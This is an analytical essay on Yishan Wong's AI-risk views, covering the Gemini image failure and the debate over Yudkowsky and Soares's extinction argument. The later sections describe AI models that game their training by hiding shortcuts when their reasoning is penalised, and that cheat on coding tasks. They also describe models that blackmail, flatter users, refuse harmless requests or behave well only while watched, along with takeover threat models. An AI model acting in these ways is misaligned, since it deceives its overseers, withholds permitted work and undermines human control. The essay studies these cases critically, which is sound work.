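# Yishan Wong on AI Risk

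## Yishan Wong's career and his account of content moderation

Yishan Wong is an American engineer and entrepreneur who ran the discussion site Reddit from 2012 to 2014 and founded the reforestation company Terraformation in 2020. He says he has heard no cogent answer to the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and he treats the public failures of AI products as evidence that developers cannot control what they build.

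Wong graduated in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001, when Silicon Valley was losing some 200,000 jobs. He had a job at PayPal, then a startup, where he worked as a senior engineering manager until 2005. He spent the next five years at Facebook, co-founded a shared-office business called Sunfire Offices, and became Reddit's CEO in March 2012. He told Royle (2023), in *Reddit's former CEO on surviving Silicon Valley's dotcom crash*, that he "randomly moved around" and worked hard wherever he landed. In April 2024 he wrote a Fortune commentary on why he had left the big technology companies for climate work.

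None of these jobs was in AI research, and Wong writes about AI as an engineer and manager. His background gives him some authority on how companies behave when a widely used product goes wrong, but less on what happens inside a neural network.

He publishes mostly on X, formerly Twitter, and many of his posts are available elsewhere only as excerpts. The excerpts often leave out the reasoning behind a quoted line, so readers can see the outline of an argument without its details.

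### Reddit and Sam Altman

Wong resigned from Reddit in 2014 after its board did not approve his plan to move the company from San Francisco to Daly City, which was less expensive and where he thought newer employees would prefer to work. Sam Altman, later chief executive of OpenAI, was then a member of the board and president of Y Combinator, the startup incubator where Reddit began.

Altman announced Wong's resignation in a blog post on 13 November 2014, about a week after it happened. In a passage that Talking Points Memo quoted, he wrote that the quarrel was over the office's "location and amount of money to spend on a lease". He added that the board had neither asked Wong to resign nor suggested it.

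This was an odd reason to leave a company with 175 million users, and some reporters said so. Marketplace's *Why the Reddit CEO stepped down* (2014) left open whether the story was true or "just corporate nonsense". Wong then confirmed it on the question-and-answer site Quora. According to htxt, he remarked that a public relations person would have made up a better story. The office was probably not the only reason he left. Entis reports in Entrepreneur that Wong conceded the dispute was a factor, and Wong also said that stress had led him to consider leaving before the disagreement.

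Altman briefly served as chief executive. Ellen Pao, whom Wong had hired the year before, then took over on an interim basis. Fortune's *Reddit's new CEO may not be interim for long* (2014) reports that co-founder Alexis Ohanian said he hoped she would stay.

Pao resigned in July 2015, after a user revolt. A few hours later, Wong commented in a Reddit thread asking people for the best long con they had ever pulled. In his telling, Reddit's founders and their friends at Y Combinator realised that they had sold the site to the magazine publisher Condé Nast too early, in 2006, and made an audacious plan to get it back. Altman replied "Cool story bro", and added that he could never have predicted the part where Wong resigned on the spot. Steve Huffman, the co-founder who had just replaced Pao, wrote, "We all had our roles to play." Manson's *The Reddit Long Con* preserves the exchange.

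Mediaite's *Former Reddit CEO Suggests Ellen Pao Firing Was Conspiracy to Sabotage Site* describes the story in Wong's comment as a joke. Gawker's *Did Reddit's Former CEO Just Reveal a "Long Con"* treats it less lightly, noting that Wong had a grievance and counted Pao as a friend. Both can be right, and a joke by a man with a grievance is poor evidence of a conspiracy. It would be a mistake to cite the comment as testimony about Altman's conduct. The history is worth knowing because Wong now criticises an industry in which Altman is a leading figure. But it is a weak reason to discount that criticism, which has to be judged on its arguments, and Wong's best-known attack on an AI product concerns Google's Gemini anyway.

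### The April 2022 thread

Wong's time at Reddit also shaped his views on content moderation, which is how a platform sets and enforces rules on what users may post. In 2012 he took a nearly absolutist position, saying of the site's more notorious communities, "We will not ban legal content even if we find it odious". During his tenure Gawker published an exposé of a Reddit user known as Violentacrez, which caused an uproar among Reddit's users. Ten years later, Wong had come to think that no very large platform could keep a promise to allow all legal content.

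Elon Musk's bid for Twitter in April 2022 prompted Wong's account of content moderation. Musk wanted looser rules, and said that a "maximally trusted and broadly inclusive" public platform was extremely important to the future of civilisation. Techdirt's *Elon Musk Demonstrates How Little He Understands About Content Moderation* replied with some impatience that founders of such sites always talk this way until they have to run them at scale. It added that a platform needs at least a little moderation to be trusted, because otherwise spam will fill it.

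Wong answered Musk in a long thread that went viral. He wrote that Musk was "in for a world of pain" and had "no idea what he's in for". His argument, as Business Insider summarised it that week, begins with the claim that Musk's ideal of free speech belongs to what Wong calls the "Old Internet". Wong argues that the web has since grown to the point where anyone can post anything at any time, and that a platform as large as Twitter is eventually forced to censor, whatever its owner believes.

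Wong thinks moderators generally don't base decisions on politics and, as Techdirt's *No, Twitter Doesn't Want To 'Censor' Anyone* puts it, "just want people to stop fighting all the time". Users who lose a post or an account tend to assume that the platform dislikes their politics. People on the left and on the right both conclude this because enforcement is hard and full of errors, and each side sees the errors that hurt it.

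Suppose that users publish 100 million posts a day and that moderators and their software judge 99.9 per cent of them correctly (these figures are invented for illustration and are not Wong's). That would be a very good record, but it would still mean 100,000 mistakes a day. If the mistakes fell at random, each political camp could gather thousands of new examples daily of its own members being unfairly punished and its opponents being unfairly spared. Each camp would circulate its own collection and never see the other. Since a perfectly impartial platform would produce both collections, neither is good evidence of bias.

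Good evidence of political bias in moderation would compare the share of harmless posts from the left that moderators wrongly remove with the same share for the right. Screenshots of removed posts can't establish these rates, however many there are, because they don't show how many harmless posts each side made in total.

Wong is right that the screenshots don't prove bias, but his argument does not show that platforms are impartial. We would expect complaints from both sides whether a platform was neutral or erred three times as often against one side as against the other. To conclude that there is no bias, Wong has to rely on what he knows of moderators' motives. He is well informed about these, but as a former head of a platform he also has the usual interest in thinking well of his own trade.

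Even if Wong were right about moderators' motives, that would not settle whether moderation is fair, because someone has to decide what counts as a fight and who started it. If one side's opinions provoke more quarrels in a given month, a moderator who cares only about peace will remove more of that side's posts, and the people who wrote them will not much care that the motive was innocent.

The word "forced" raises a further difficulty. Econlib's *Content moderation is difficult* (2022) agrees with Wong that people will complain wherever a platform draws the line. It also holds that moderation by large companies tends to reflect market forces, at least to some extent. If so, the companies moderate because their business requires it, which fits Wong's account. But users stay on a dominant site because everyone else is there, and this gives its owner some power to ignore the market. An owner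 with strong opinions might therefore impose them. Econlib expected Musk's tenure to test how far that power went.

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. By mid-November the company had laid off much of its staff and cut some 4,400 contract workers, according to WIRED's *Twitter's Moderation System Is in Tatters* (2022). Disinformation researchers who had spent years building contacts inside the company told the magazine, shortly after Brazil's presidential runoff, that nobody was answering their reports any more. On 23 November Twitter stopped enforcing its policy against misleading claims about Covid. Musk also began reinstating about 62,000 accounts that had broken earlier rules, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk Continues Along The Content Moderation Learning Curve* (2022).

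Yet the company did not give up moderation. It announced that it would rely more on reducing the visibility of offending posts, under the slogan "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach". This fits Wong's claim that a large platform ends up restricting speech under any owner. But Musk chose to change the rules a good deal within weeks of taking over, which fits less well with the suggestion that a platform's scale dictates how much speech it restricts. Wong's prediction of "a world of pain" held up well over those first months, though such a prediction would be hard to get wrong about any contested takeover of a social network.

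In one aside, Wong complained that AI moderation models make "inhumane/dystopian judgments that can't be appealed". In 2022 such a model was typically a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort posts into acceptable and forbidden. Platforms use classifiers because no human workforce could read every post.

The phrase combines two complaints. The first is that the judgments are bad. For instance, a classifier might remove a post that quotes a threat in order to report it, because the words resemble those of real threats. The second is that the user has no recourse. Human moderators also make mistakes, but a person can listen to an explanation and reverse a decision. Appeals need staff, and platforms use the software in large part to save on staff.

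This complaint about existing tools is easy to agree with, but it is weaker than the view of AI that Wong would later express. A company that knowingly runs a flawed filter because people are expensive has chosen to save money, and could hire reviewers instead. The problem is different and more serious if a company cannot get its system to behave no matter how much it spends. Public failures from the two problems can look the same from outside, so an embarrassing output does not by itself show which one occurred.

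### Language models and the terms of the debate

A year after the thread, the argument about AI had shifted to large language models, which developers train to predict text and then to follow instructions. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought these models to a mass audience. By the spring of 2023, thousands of people, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, were calling for a pause in AI development.

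Wong sounded cheerful about AI when he spoke to Royle that April, in one of his few press interviews to touch on the technology. The interview was about layoffs, and Wong advised technology workers to move into AI. He said the excitement might feel like a "hype train", but there was a great deal of "value overhang" behind it. He appears to have meant that the available models could do far more than anyone had yet used them for. He thought that even if the campaign for a pause succeeded, a decade's worth of innovation had already been released in the previous few months, and people without much technical skill could build valuable applications on top of it.

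The article does not mention extinction. A technology can be very useful at its present level and very dangerous at a later one, so this is not necessarily a contradiction. The debate has its own vocabulary for what separates those levels.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) introduction to extinction risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) describe the leading companies' stated goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", from theoretical physics to handling social situations. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bensinger and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military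 and economic ones.

They expect superintelligence to follow quickly once AI reaches human-level generality. One of their examples is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The example shows that human ability is not a natural stopping point, but it is a less reliable guide to speed. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times, while much intellectual work lacks these advantages.

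Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Most of the difficulty comes from the unforeseen situations, because developers can test and correct a model only in situations they think of. Wong accepts the doom argument, which owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *The Problem*. According to this argument, such methods will fail for AI far more capable than humans, and the failure would probably end humanity.

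In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current large language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If that is right, good behaviour from a chatbot is limited comfort, because the hard cases lie ahead. The difference between present and future systems also complicates arguments from bad behaviour. A chatbot that misbehaves in public shows that its developer failed to get what it wanted on that occasion, but to conclude anything about superintelligence, one needs a reason to think the cause of the failure will persist as systems improve.

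## The Gemini image failure as evidence about alignment

At the start of February 2024, Google let its chatbot Gemini draw pictures of people. It withdrew the feature three weeks later, after users had shared the results widely on X. Gemini had drawn Nazi soldiers and Vikings as Black, and had drawn popes and American Founding Fathers in much the same way. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that Gemini also seemed to refuse to draw white people.

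Google announced the pause on 22 February. Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said that Google designs its image tools to "reflect our global user base" and would continue to do so for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog (Fortune, 2024). Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained more fully the next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones.

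Google had reasons to want Gemini to show a range of people. Image generators tend to produce the most common version of whatever a user asks for, so a request for a pirate will mostly return white pirates. Allyn (2024) reports that Google was also hoping to avoid another controversy over race, after its photo app tagged pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015.

Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear* gives the most detailed account of the mechanism, though it relies on unnamed employees and is openly hostile to the company. When a user asked for a picture, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite it. Google had trained this smaller model on examples written by a third model, which worked from several pages of instructions about diversity. A request for an auto mechanic might become requests for an Asian mechanic laughing, a Black woman holding a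 wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The image generator then checked the new wording for forbidden content such as self-harm, drew the pictures, and checked those too. None of the checks Solana lists tested whether a diverse range of people suited the subject.

Some users reported that when they asked for, say, a medieval English king with a sign but didn't specify what the sign should say, the generator wrote the hidden added words on it.

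### Wong's thread

Wong posted his thread on 23 February, while most of the argument was about Google's politics. He wrote that the affair was "not really about woke/DEI" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion) and that people obsessing over this had missed a much bigger problem, according to Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

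1. Google did not intend Gemini to draw Black Nazi soldiers.
2. Gemini drew them because of instructions that Google had given it.
3. So Google instructed a model and got results that it did not predict.
4. A developer that cannot predict what its instructions will produce does not have the model under control, whatever the instructions were for.

Wong deliberately gives Google the benefit of the doubt. If Google had wanted the pictures, the episode would be evidence of its taste but not of its control over the model. The politics are irrelevant for the same reason. If Google had told the model to make every picture cheerful, and a user who asked for a funeral got grinning mourners, nobody would have written angry columns, but steps 2 to 4 would be the same.

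He illustrates the point with Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws meant to keep people safe, but they still do alarming things. People assume the robots have broken down, when in fact they are following the laws. In the later novels, as Wong tells it, the robots arrive at a "Zeroth Law" and conclude that they should irradiate the Earth to drive humanity into the galaxy.

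Asimov's early stories fit Gemini quite well, since in both a sensible rule meets a case its writers hadn't provided for. The Zeroth Law fits badly, because the robots in that case reason about what their laws are for and reach their own conclusion, while the model that rewrote Gemini's requests seems to have added ethnicities without considering the purpose of the rule. The doom argument is mostly about systems that reason about their rules as those robots do.

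In a post addressed to Yudkowsky, Wong generalized from Gemini, claiming that any comic error an AI system makes on a large scale is evidence that we cannot align AI. This is a much broader claim than the thread makes about one company and one product, since it covers every such error and draws a conclusion about whether alignment is possible.

### Whether Google meant it

Many people replied to Wong that the first step of his argument was false. *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) collected the views of former employees who thought so. One of them, an AI researcher who had worked at Google Brain, said of the model, "It's just a series of decisions that humans have made."

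The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests, because most of it concerns hiring and office culture. Shaun Maguire, the most prominent witness, worked for Google's investment arm, which called his account of its hiring baseless, and he left in 2019, well before Gemini existed. A company can have the culture these people describe without wanting its image generator to depict Nazis as Black.

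Another recent employee drew the opposite conclusion in Good Tech Things' *The end is Gemi nigh*, which argues that a company bent on propaganda would probably not have admitted the problem at once and switched the feature off. But a company that was content with its product until the public outcry would have done the same, so the quick retreat is weak evidence of what Google wanted beforehand.

Google intended its policy of showing a range of people, and both Krawczyk and Raghavan defended it. But Google probably did not intend the pictures of Black and Asian Nazis. Even Solana, who believes that Google's product was biased against white people, reports that the Gemini team regarded those pictures as the embarrassing part. So Wong's first step is probably true of the pictures he chose. It is less certain for the scarcity of white people in ordinary scenes, which some of the staff may not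 have minded.

The weak point is step 3. If a system adds a range of ethnicities to every request for a picture of people, it will add them to a request for Nazi soldiers. Anyone who read the instruction and thought briefly about history could have predicted this without knowing anything about neural networks. People close to the project told Solana that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. If they are right, some of Google's staff foresaw this result, which came from a model that more or less followed its instructions.

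That seriously weakens Wong's argument, which depends on a gap between what a developer tells a model to do and what the model does. In the famous pictures, the gap was mostly between what Google told the model to do and what Google would have wanted if it had thought harder.

Other parts of the affair support Wong's claim better, though they got less attention. The second fault Raghavan described, the model's growing caution, does not obviously follow from the diversity instruction, and Google says it went well beyond what the company intended. Gemini's written answers also had problems. When asked whether Elon Musk's posts or Hitler had done more harm, Gemini replied that it was hard to say. Block and Reingold quote Google's co-founder Sergey Brin telling an audience in March, "We haven't fully understood why it leans left in many cases". An executive has good reason to prefer this explanation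 to saying the lean was deliberate. But Brin was still admitting that the people who built the model could not fully explain its behaviour, which is closer to what Wong was claiming than the Viking images are.

### Mowshowitz's defence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read surveys of AI news, discussed the thread within a week and defended its main point. He conceded that the outcome was easy to predict from the instruction, and considered this a strong point for those who think Google acted deliberately. His own guess was that Google partly failed to foresee what the system would produce and partly failed to foresee how people would react.

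Wong gives two replies to the charge that Google intended the result. The first is that the team, whatever its politics, did not get the result it wanted. The second is that a deliberate failure would also be alarming, because knowing how to align a system doesn't help if the people in charge choose badly. This is true, but it is a worry about who gives the orders, and it doesn't support the claim that models don't follow them. We still need to keep track of whether the failure was accidental or deliberate, because each would be evidence of a different problem.

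Another objection is that Gemini was a failure of "AI ethics", the field that deals with bias and representation, and has nothing to do with alignment or the survival of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that people confuse the two, and that this is harmful. He fears that the public will associate every restriction on AI with silly pictures, and will then oppose the restrictions that matter. But he thinks the important lessons concern how we direct and control AI. Google tried to make its model behave in a certain way, and the model didn't behave as intended on ordinary requests, even though no one was trying to trick it.

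Wong is right under the usual definition of alignment, because Google wanted variety among dog-walkers and accuracy about the 1930s and did not get both. But the objection has some force against using the failure to argue that AI could cause extinction. The failure did not depend on the model being clever. A simple program that added a random ethnicity to every prompt about people would have produced the same images of Vikings. A mistake that such a crude system could have made adds little to an argument about systems far more capable than humans.

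Another complaint is that the problem was easy to fix. Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators at the University of Washington, was disappointed that Raghavan would not promise an end to offensive results. He told WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* that this should have been a fairly low bar for a company with so much data. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He suspects that he and one engineer could build a system in a day that works about 99 per cent of the time. It would ask the language model how often one would expect to see a given kind of person in the requested scene, and adjust the picture accordingly. He thinks it would be incredibly hard to reach 99.99 per cent without much extra computing and with users trying to break the system.

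Google took longer than a day to restore the feature. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said that February that he hoped to have it back within weeks, but it didn't return until the end of August, and at first only for paying customers. Embarrassment may have contributed to the delay as much as the difficulty of the fix.

Mowshowitz's main reply is that an easy fix is no use if nobody applies it. Alignment techniques have to work as real companies implement them, and real companies hurry, ignore warnings and make stupid mistakes. A safety plan that depends on companies avoiding such mistakes is therefore a poor one. Google was under great pressure to catch up with OpenAI at the time, and it announced a new version of Gemini about a week after releasing the previous one.

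I find no good answer to this argument in the objections. It holds even though the outcome turned out to be predictable, and the warnings make it stronger. It differs slightly from Wong's argument, because Wong infers from the pictures that developers cannot control their models, while Mowshowitz infers that developers may fail to use the control they have. Better techniques would help with the first problem, but the second calls for slower launches or for someone with the authority to stop them.

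### What a comic error is worth as evidence

Wong's general rule says that a comic error is evidence, and in the loosest sense it nearly always is. What matters is how much. The standard way to work this out is to compare how likely the error would be if developers lacked reliable control of their models with how likely it would be if they had it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the error without reliable control ÷ chance of the error with it)

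Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company without reliable control has a 50 per cent chance of shipping an error like Gemini's, and that a company with reliable control has a 5 per cent chance. The error then raises the odds that the company lacks reliable control tenfold. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 91 per cent confident that it lacks such control.

Now suppose the company is in a hurry, skips the tests and ignores the warnings, so that it has a 40 per cent chance of shipping the error even if it can reliably control its model. The odds then shift by a factor of only 1.25, and the undecided person moves from 50 per cent to about 56. Haste would probably also raise the chance that a company without control ships the error, but the rule would still fail. Even if that chance were 100 per cent, the odds would shift by a factor of 2.5.

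Gemini looks much more like the hurried case, given the competitive pressure, the reported warnings and Raghavan's promise of "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

The word "any" is a bigger problem. If companies launch twenty AI products in a year, each with reliable control and only a 5 per cent chance of a comic error, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one will make such an error, and people will hear about that one. A collection of funny failures therefore does not show how often AI products fail. Wong made a similar point in 2022, when he argued that users mistake a huge platform's inevitable errors for bias.

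Nor would a high rate today establish that we "cannot" align AI. It would show that companies do not reliably do so at present.

### Grok and Gemini 4 Argon

Two later incidents can be compared with the Gemini failure. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the bot's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI removed the instructions.

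The Grok episode was a darkly comic error on a large scale, and it supports Wong somewhat better than Gemini's Vikings do. Gemini was told to show diverse people and did so, while Grok was told to be blunt and ended up praising Hitler. But most of the earlier doubts still apply. The company was in a hurry, its owner had wanted a less politically correct bot, telling a bot to copy the tone of strangers on X carries a foreseeable risk, and deleting a few lines of text ended the episode.

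The other incident took place in training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, Google describes a run in which it penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before answering as well. Google reports that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, so anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But Google also reports that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

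The Argon case supports Wong's inference better than the Grok case does. Google clearly did not want hidden shortcuts, so there is no dispute over intent. Google also published figures, whereas the evidence on Grok is mainly screenshots. The case also shows the gap between intent and result that Wong's inference needs, because Google applied pressure against a behaviour and got a hidden version of it.

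Researchers at OpenAI had already reported in 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions, and Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise reasoning deliberately. Foresight would have helped less here than in 2024. If Google had thought about Nazi soldiers in time, it could have changed the instruction and produced images that were both varied and accurate. A developer that foresees the Argon result can avoid penalising the reasoning, but its model will still take shortcuts, some of them unmentioned, and the developer will still need a way to stop them.

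Human error still played a part, since the penalty reached the reasoning by accident. But the training run gives a reason to think that this kind of failure could persist as models improve, because training acts on what developers can observe, and a more capable model may be better at hiding things from them. A single run cannot show that the problem is unsolvable. Wong's rule would have missed this case because nothing about it was comic.

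## His claim that the case for AI doom has not been answered

On 28 January 2025, the same week as his thread on the Chinese company DeepSeek, Wong wrote on X that he had heard no cogent rebuttal to the canonical "doomer" argument. He said Eliezer Yudkowsky and Kat Woods come closest to stating it. Woods campaigns on AI risk and co-founded the charity Nonlinear.

Wong's claim is about the quality of the replies, and it could be true even if AI is safe, because people often defend true beliefs badly. To judge the claim, we need to look at the argument for AI doom. The fullest popular version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published that September. Wong can't have been thinking of the book, but Yudkowsky had made much the same case for years.

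### The argument

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on parables, and critics grumble that they have to assemble the premises before they can answer them. One such complaint comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the most pointed reply to the book. Its authors founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the outcome. Stripped of its parables, the argument runs roughly as follows:

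1. AI developers can build superintelligence.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would have reason to take resources that people need, and to resist correction.
4. Humans would lose the conflict.
5. There would be no second try.

If all five hold, anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think this close to certain.

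It has become harder to doubt that developers can build such a thing. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project that AI able to match an AI company's own researchers will arrive sometime in 2027. Such a system could then work on its successors. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which AI kills almost everyone, so it was unlikely to play down the danger. But the argument doesn't depend on AI reaching that level in 2027.

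An AI whose goals differ from ours can come into conflict with people without hating anyone. Whatever a system is trying to do, it can usually do more of it with more land, energy and computers, and it will probably fail if somebody switches it off or gives it new goals. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who have nothing against ants but put up a skyscraper on the site of an ant heap.

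An obvious response is to build systems with no aims of their own. The scientist Michael Nielsen doubts that companies will limit themselves to such systems. In Nielsen (2025), *ASI existential risk*, he points out that personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better when they can act for themselves. He is surely right about the incentives, but the case for doom needs more than systems that act for themselves. An assistant can book flights unsupervised without pursuing any goal so hard that people become obstacles.

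AI Impacts, a research group, sets out the usual argument that humans dominate other animals because we are cleverer, so we should expect to lose control to something cleverer than us. It also lists objections, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to have dominated them. This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as a single quantity that decides who wins. But elephants have never built anything, while human dominance rests on tools and on knowledge that people hand down. AI systems already learn from that knowledge.

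A related objection is that Yudkowsky overrates what thinking can do without experiments. He once suggested that a superintelligence might hypothesise general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple, and readers of Understanding AI have argued about whether that is possible. The sceptics' doubts are reasonable, since three frames fit a great many theories. But this limit would give us little protection, because a superintelligence would also have the internet, and probably people willing to run experiments for it.

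### Evolution and training

Most of the dispute concerns goals. Yudkowsky and Soares support their view with a comparison to natural selection. Our ancestors left more children if they liked sugar and fat, so natural selection gave us a taste for both, but not a wish to leave as many descendants as possible. Once people could make whatever they liked, they made ice cream, which nobody watching those ancestors would have predicted.

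Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to work as natural selection did. The system would acquire drives that correlated with good scores during training, and it would satisfy them in unforeseen ways once it had the power to do so.

Barnett and colleagues think the comparison fails. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, and they think it is more like the way a person learns. Someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for".

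They are right about the genome, and this weakens any inference from ice cream to AI. But natural selection and gradient descent both select by results. Natural selection kept whatever made animals reproduce, and gradient descent keeps whatever makes a model score well, regardless of motive. Suppose one model's goal is to be honest and another's is to seem honest to its graders. Wherever the graders can't tell the difference, the two will get the same score, and training will not favour the honest one. Control over every parameter doesn't help, because training uses that control to raise the score. The hidden shortcuts in Google's Argon training run are an example.

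Barnett and colleagues could have made more of the advantages that developers have over natural selection. Developers know what they want. They can stop, change the training data and start again, and they can try to read a model's goals from its internal workings, though Yudkowsky and Soares think the tools for this are nowhere near good enough.

The lending example supports Barnett and colleagues less than it seems to. Medieval Europe condemned interest, but its merchants devised contracts that paid it under other names. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay point by point, makes a similar point about sex outside marriage, which many cultures have condemned without preventing. Children are also born with human instincts, which is why S.K. expects even superintelligent humans to be easier to align than AI. Language models may acquire something similar from the vast amount of human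 writing they learn from, though nobody knows to what extent.

### Whether the argument can be tested

In the essay, Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory makes no predictions about the systems we have. They ask for a theory that has already passed some test, and don't demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, which would be unreasonable. They call this theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because Yudkowsky and Soares find it compatible with both friendly and unfriendly chatbots. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that such capable models would be so easy to make friendly.

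Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix. It includes a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect such behaviour if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person.

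This answer proves too little, because language models learn from human writing and almost anything they do will resemble something a human has done. A theory of "human drives" that covers flattery, blackmail and Nazism is itself hard to falsify. S.K. offers a better candidate for an alien drive. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a fixation on spirals that people struggle to explain.

It is also unclear why the distinction matters. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the talk of alien preferences a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences might be a disaster too. That seems right, because the argument only needs goals that conflict with ours, and humans have often had goals that conflict with those of other humans.

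Barnett and colleagues make a stronger point about the friendly behaviour. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be plotting to poison the office, but we rightly ignore that possibility without specific evidence. They ask why we should treat a helpful chatbot differently. Nobody trained the coworker to seem friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the chatbot over and over until it sounded friendly, so its friendliness is "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside.

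Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat MechaHitler as strong evidence of bad goals while giving little weight to a pleasant chat as evidence of good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with bad goals behaves well in 90 per cent of conversations and a model with good goals in 99 per cent. One bad conversation then multiplies the odds that the model has bad goals by ten (10 per cent divided by 1 per cent), while one good conversation multiplies them by only 0.91 (90 divided by 99).

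They cannot dismiss the pleasant chats as evidence. On these numbers, about 24 good conversations would cancel out a bad one, and people have millions every day. The defence has to be that these conversations are not independent. If training taught a model to seem friendly whatever its goals, the millionth friendly answer adds almost nothing to the first thousand. This is plausible for ordinary chat, but less so when people give models new tools and unfamiliar work, which they now do all the time. Wong's rule about comic errors has the same problem, because if a comic error is evidence that we cannot align AI, a stretch without one is evidence that we can.

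Other readers objected that a logical argument doesn't need experiments, and that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable. Both points are fair and explain why the evidence might be missing, but they don't replace it. An argument without evidence has to be very rigorous to support near-certainty.

### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is the gap between "before" and "after" AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone. Engineers can test and correct AI before that point, but afterward one failure is fatal, so methods they could only try out on weak systems have to work on a strong one the first time.

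Barnett and colleagues ask why the change should be so sharp. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, and that people will notice problems and fix them. OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way, without a general solution to alignment.

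This is the best reply in the essay, but it depends on developers being able to see the problems. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company improves its models step by step, and one of them acquires bad goals without anyone noticing because its reasoning is no longer readable. A story is not evidence that this will happen. But S.K. also argues more generally that leading models are probably aware when someone is testing them, and that a model which knows it cannot yet escape has little reason to try. Its good behaviour in the middle stage would then be little evidence of what it would do later.

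Barnett and colleagues' argument has some merit even here. Concealment would defeat their argument only if nearly every model in the middle stage were good at it, and the first models to attempt deception will probably be clumsy and get caught. The outcome then depends on whether developers find the cause or simply train the model until they stop catching it.

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the middle stage could also be much shorter than the decades engineers had to make cars and planes safe.

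### Nielsen's different danger

Nielsen agrees that superintelligence might end humanity, but he thinks the usual argument is wrong about where the danger comes from. In his view, the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it.

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. It made several attempts to use chemical and biological weapons, and it killed dozens of people. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would supply the competence that such groups have mostly lacked.

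A developer can train its model to refuse, but other developers may not, and refusals are cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an open-weight model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents. Alignment therefore does not solve the problem, and a model that did what its user intended would make it worse.

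Nielsen's case rests on whether the world contains a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. He admits that nobody knows of one. A sceptic can reply that defenders would also have superintelligence, and could use it to screen orders for genetic material or develop vaccines. Nielsen considers this the best sceptical response, but answers that institutions may adapt too slowly. He may be right, but this is a judgement he doesn't claim to have proved.

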